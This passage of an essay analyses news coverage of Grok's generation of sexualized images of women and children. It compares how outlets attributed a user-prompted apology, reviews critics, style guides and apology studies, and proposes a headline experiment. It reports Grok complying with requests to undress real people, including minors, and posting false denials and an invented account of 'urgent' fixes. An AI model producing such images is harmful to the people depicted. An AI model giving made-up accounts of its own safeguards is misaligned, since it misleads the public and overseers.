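So reporters who gave the impression that xAI had spoken often did it largely through their choice of verbs, without naming xAI as the speaker. The table compares the wording of nine outlets. The CNBC, Newsweek and Engadget phrases are taken from quotations in Parker Molloy's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*.

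| Outlet | Wording | Who seems to be speaking |
|---|---|---|
| The Daily Beast | "X Admits" (headline) | The company |
| CBS News | Grok "acknowledged" lapses; "the admission" | A chatbot that knows what went wrong |
| Newsweek | "Grok Apologizes" (headline) | A chatbot that is sorry |
| CNBC | Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the issue | A chatbot that repairs itself |
| Deutsche Welle (Fatimah) | Grok "is searching for solutions" | A chatbot that repairs itself |
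| Reuters, first version (Mishra and Sriram) | "Grok says" (headline) | A chatbot |
| Engadget | An "apology", in quotation marks, from "the bot itself" | A chatbot, with some doubt about the apology |
| CNN (Gold) | "When prompted by users, Grok itself acknowledged" | A chatbot answering users |
| Ars Technica | "xAI silent" (headline) | Nobody at the company |

CNBC and Deutsche Welle presented Grok as making the repairs, which only people at xAI could do. Gold's report is the most informative of those that quote Grok as a source, because she mentioned the users' prompts and separately quoted the xAI employee who had written about tightening the guardrails. Her readers could compare the program's text with a person's.

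Small differences elsewhere had a similar effect. Gold referred to "xAI's own" acceptable use policy, whereas Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that Grok had apparently violated "its own" policy, as if the chatbot had adopted the rules itself. The London Economic even reported the version in the voice of Jar Jar Binks as a "bizarre apology" from Grok, although almost anyone reading it would suspect that somebody had asked for it.

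### How Reuters changed its story

Reuters changed its coverage within a day. By late Friday afternoon, Pacific time, it had published *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny over sexualized images of women* (2026), which opens with xAI and the allegations against it. The longer version that followed under a third headline, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), no longer quotes Grok on lapses or fixes.

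In place of those quotations, the reporters gave their own findings. They reviewed public requests sent to Grok over ten minutes at midday Eastern time on Friday and counted 102 attempts to have it put people into bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the targets were young women, and the reporters separately found several cases involving children. They also interviewed Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, who had seen strangers asking for such pictures of her and assumed the chatbot would refuse.

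According to the longer story, Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group The Midas Project, told Reuters that his group and others had warned xAI in August 2025 that its image generator could be misused in this way.

Comparing the versions helps show whether the wording mattered. People who read only the first story were told that the lapses had been found and that improvements were on the way, based on the output of a program with no known access to either fact. The last story reported that the tool was still complying with requests that Friday and that the company had been warned.

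As Techdirt noted, the old headline remained visible in the web address of Reuters' rewritten article. The first version also survived on other sites that republish Reuters stories. The copy on the Canadian site CP24 has the original headline and adds that CTVNews.ca asked xAI whether a spokesperson or an AI had written the statement, and received the same automatic reply as Reuters. CTVNews.ca was right to ask, and readers learned more from the unanswered question than they would have from another Grok quotation.

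In the rewritten story, Reuters attributes the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" to xAI as a "statement", and the critics of the headlines also treat it as the company's word. That attribution is reasonable even though no employee wrote the reply to a particular reporter, because somebody at the company presumably chose the words and decided to send them to everyone who wrote to the press address. Nobody is known to have made a comparable decision about the safeguards post.

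### The critics' argument

Molloy, Mike Masnick of Techdirt and Kyle Orland of Ars Technica criticized the coverage on similar grounds. They argued that a language model wrote the apology because a user asked for one, just as it wrote a defiant statement and a Jar Jar Binks version for other users. The text therefore reflects the user's request and is little evidence of regret or responsibility at xAI.

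No one at xAI had issued a statement either. Molloy calls wording such as "Grok says" "a gift to tech companies". She thinks readers who see it will still conclude that someone at the company has identified the problem and is dealing with it. Executives then have less reason to answer questions, because the story already seems to contain an answer.

Molloy would have focused the story on the company's refusal to answer. One of her suggested headlines is "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'". She also points to reporting that did not depend on the chatbot. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that twelve current and former xAI workers had regularly encountered sexual material involving children while working on the chatbot. According to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the company had filed no reports of such material in 2024. Reporters could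 have asked an executive about both in January.

The claims about how the apology came about are well supported. But Masnick went too far when he wrote that there was "no evidence at all" that xAI saw a failure or was changing anything. The employee's reply of January 1 was some evidence that the company was working on its guardrails. Masnick had stronger evidence in a count by Wired, which showed that whatever xAI was doing had not yet stopped the images. Wired's reporters found that Grok had published at least 90 images of women in swimwear or various states of undress in under five minutes on Tuesday, January 6.

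Some readers did take Grok's words for the company's, as Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN did in the CBS News article. Molloy's article is about this mistake, but late in it she makes the mistake herself, including Grok's phrase "lapses in safeguards" in a list of xAI's excuses for earlier scandals. Ordinary readers can hardly be blamed for doing the same.

The evidence is weaker that the headlines protected xAI, because officials with the power to demand answers do not seem to have been satisfied by Grok's. French ministers and India's IT ministry acted on the day of the safeguards post. By January 6, the story was about governments. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, led with their reaction and quoted X's Safety account and the automatic email as the company's response.

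Careless attribution can hurt a company as well as help it. Baltimore's lawyers later relied on the CBS News article in their complaint against xAI, and its wording helped their case.

### In defense of "Grok said"

"Grok said" is literally accurate in ordinary English. People say that a sign says "closed" or that a letter says the rent is due, and nobody takes them to mean that either one has a mind. Molloy objects even to "says", because she thinks Grok cannot perform speech acts. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, and a reporter doesn't have to settle that before quoting a post.

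"Apologizes" is harder to defend, since it normally means that the speaker has taken responsibility for something. A writer who uses "admits" or "acknowledges" endorses what follows as true and implies that the speaker knew it. When CBS News wrote that Grok had "acknowledged" lapses, it vouched for a claim it had no evident way to check. A reporter who uses "said" or "wrote" leaves open whether the claim is true.

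Grok's posts were also news. Readers had good reason to want to know that a company's product had described one of its own images as possibly illegal on that company's platform, and had denied making such images in other posts. If reporters had ignored everything Grok wrote, they would have left out the false denials of January 2 as well as the apology.

Lorenz also criticized the headlines, but the technology journalist Casey Newton told her he had "some sympathy" for reporters who had sought comment from the company, got a rude brush-off and had only Grok's reply. That explains their choice, but a reporter without a company statement can say so and still quote the chatbot. The Hill came close to this when it wrote that it had contacted X and xAI for comment and that Grok's apology followed a user's request.

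Lorenz compares quoting Grok to treating headlines in Google's search results as Google's official response to a scandal. The comparison is a useful warning about who is authorized to speak, but it misdescribes where the words come from. Other people write the headlines that Google lists, whereas Grok's replies have no such outside author. The Munich court relied on much the same difference when it held Google responsible for its AI overviews. A reporter can therefore fairly write "xAI's chatbot said", which ties the text to the company that made the product. Writing "xAI said" would also claim that people at the company decided to make the statement.

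Some reporters covered the chatbot's behavior without relying on its statements as evidence. Bryce Elder of the Financial Times had Grok add clown makeup to pictures of people who worked at X and xAI, and published the results with their names. Masnick admired the piece. It let readers see for themselves that Grok would alter a real person's photograph on request, and it drew attention to the people running the companies.

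### What style guides advise

The Associated Press stylebook, which many American newsrooms use, has advised journalists since 2023 to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems. PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules* explains this as a warning against writing as if AI had thoughts or feelings. "Grok apologizes" seems to conflict with this advice because readers take an apology to express regret, though "Grok says" is probably acceptable.

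The AP's advice not to quote company representatives on the power of their technology without checking what they say fits the safeguards post better. The AP was thinking of boasts by developers, but the same caution makes sense for reassurances from a developer's chatbot. Journalists needed to check the claim that xAI was "urgently" fixing something, or at least say that nobody at the company had confirmed it.

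The stylebook's advice on social media may even have encouraged the problem. According to PR Daily, the AP accepts the phrase "said in a post on X", and Mishra and Sriram used it to report Grok's statement that there were isolated cases. The phrase gives readers most of what they need to know about a post from a person's account, but it leaves out that Grok's post was an automatic answer to somebody. Mishra and Sriram could have written "said in a reply to a user", which is about as short.

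The AP expanded its stylebook's chapter on AI in the 58th edition, released in May 2026. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists new entries on AI agents, "AI slop" (low-quality, mass-produced content) and "vibe coding" (using AI to help write software). None of the three is about quoting a chatbot on its developer's conduct. The AP defines agents as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advises writers to explain the specific use. That advice is good for Grok too, because readers needed to know that it answered questions automatically and had no known role in announcing company news.

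Advocacy groups and specialist outlets have proposed stricter rules for describing chatbots. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, recommends "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" instead of "the chatbot changed its mind". It argues that humanlike wording implies that the software is responsible for what it does and so draws attention away from its developer.

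Williams and Tobin-Miyaji give an example that resembles the Grok apology. A mother asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong in conversations during which her son had become manic and delusional. It produced a long, seemingly self-reflective account of how it had failed him. They say that ChatGPT cannot meaningfully "admit" anything and that the text merely resembles what people write when they analyze errors. The son's conversations were presumably better evidence of what ChatGPT had done than its own account. Likewise, the images Grok published are better evidence of its safeguards than anything it wrote about them.

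Tech Policy Press' *Choosing Our Words Carefully* describes principles that Emily Tucker set out for a research center at Georgetown University. Under these principles, writers should explain specifically what the technology is, name the company responsible for it, say where corporate or government secrecy limits what they know, and attribute agency only to the people who build and use the technology. The outlet says it has "more or less" tried to follow the principles.

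Tucker's last principle is harder to apply to Grok than it seems. A reporter who refuses to make the chatbot the subject of a sentence may write "xAI apologized", which is worse than "Grok apologized" because it also misreports what the people at the company did. The sentence should mention both the user and the company, as in "A user had xAI's chatbot write an apology, and the company did not comment." That works in an article and is only a little long for a headline.

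### How people react to a chatbot's apology

Critics of the headlines assume that readers may blame a humanlike chatbot when they should blame its developer. Experiments can test this assumption. The closest evidence comes from research on how people respond when a chatbot apologizes for a small mistake.

Ashktorab and colleagues recruited 195 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They set aside the first 20 responses as a pilot and excluded 13 more people who failed attention checks or gave poor answers, which left 162. They had registered in advance how they would collect and analyze the data, so they had less freedom to pick out flattering results.

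Each participant read conversations between a fictional user, Alice, and a chatbot that made one of three errors. It steered her toward nursing or teaching in a way that suggested gender bias, invented an academic article, or confused the time zone of a reservation. After Alice pointed out the problem, the participant chose the better of two possible replies.

Every reply corrected the error in the same way, so only the apology differed. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added a reason, such as a failure to account for the time zone. An empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the trouble the mistake might have caused. Participants made nine choices, comparing each pair of apologies for each error, and a tenth conversation served as an attention check.

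Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they favored the empathic one for the biased career advice and had no clear preference for the invented article. There was no significant difference between the errors in how angry participants said they would be or whether they would stop using the chatbot. They were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the mix-up over the time than after either of the other mistakes.

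The general preference for explanations is a reason to worry about Grok. Ashktorab and colleagues wrote the explanations in their study themselves, so they could make sure the explanations fit the errors. Grok's user asked for a note explaining what had happened, but the model had no known way to find out how the safeguards had failed. If people like explanations from chatbots, an invented one may be more persuasive than a plain "sorry" and will do more damage if they believe it.

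Ashktorab and colleagues also review earlier research with similar findings. People found robots more likable when they apologized, and more capable when they also offered a plan for correcting the error. Machines preserved trust better when they accepted fault, for example by citing the failure of an internal part, than when they shifted the blame. One study found that accepting fault worked best for humanlike agents, while machinelike agents did better when they blamed outside circumstances.

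Grok's posts had several of these features. It wrote in the first person, named an internal failure and said that xAI was reviewing or fixing the problem. A machine that does this honestly may deserve the extra trust, but Grok's readers had no assurance that its posts were honest. The experiments also concern trust in the machine rather than blame for the company that built it.

### Do people blame the chatbot or its maker?

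Ashktorab and colleagues did address something closer to the critics' concern by asking participants to rate how far chatbots control, and are responsible for, their own decisions, actions and the consequences. The average rating was low, at 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 7. In about 39 percent of the written explanations, participants said that a chatbot is just programmed code. In another 31 percent, they pointed to the people who make or use chatbots, and one participant wrote that "the humans behind the AI are responsible."

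These answers count against the idea that "Grok apologizes" would lead most readers to blame Grok instead of xAI. But 86 percent of participants reported moderate to high familiarity with chatbots, so they may have been harder to mislead than the general public. They also answered a general question, without first reading a news story in which a chatbot expressed deep regret.

People's considered opinions may also differ from how they react at the time. Magnus and colleagues make this point using the "Computers are Social Actors" theory, which holds that humanlike and apparently empathic features strongly influence how people respond to a machine. A user might consider a chatbot's apology empty words and still feel reassured by it during the conversation. The 2.53 average measures considered opinions, so it doesn't show whether people feel reassured at the time.

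The results do not easily apply to the images. In all three conversations, Alice was both the user and the person affected by the mistake, and the chatbot could correct it in its next sentence, after which she thanked it. The two girls in the image were not part of the conversation, and no reply from Grok could undo the publication. Ashktorab and colleagues warn that a rote apology for significant harm may be insulting. An explanatory apology might be just as unwelcome to a victim who suspects that a program made up the explanation, but they did not test that.

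Their experiment also compared the chatbot's apologies only with one another. It had no version in which the chatbot corrected its mistake without apologizing, and none in which the developer apologized. It therefore cannot show whether a chatbot's apology reduces the blame people assign to the company, even for a mistaken reservation.

To test the critics' claim, researchers could show groups of randomly chosen readers the same facts about the images, each under a different headline, such as "Grok apologizes", "xAI apologizes" or "xAI declines to comment". They would need to ask both how much the company was to blame and whether it was fixing the problem, because a headline could mislead readers about the fix without changing how much they blamed the company. For example, a parent might hold xAI entirely responsible and still leave a child's photographs on X, believing that xAI's engineers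 were urgently repairing the tool.
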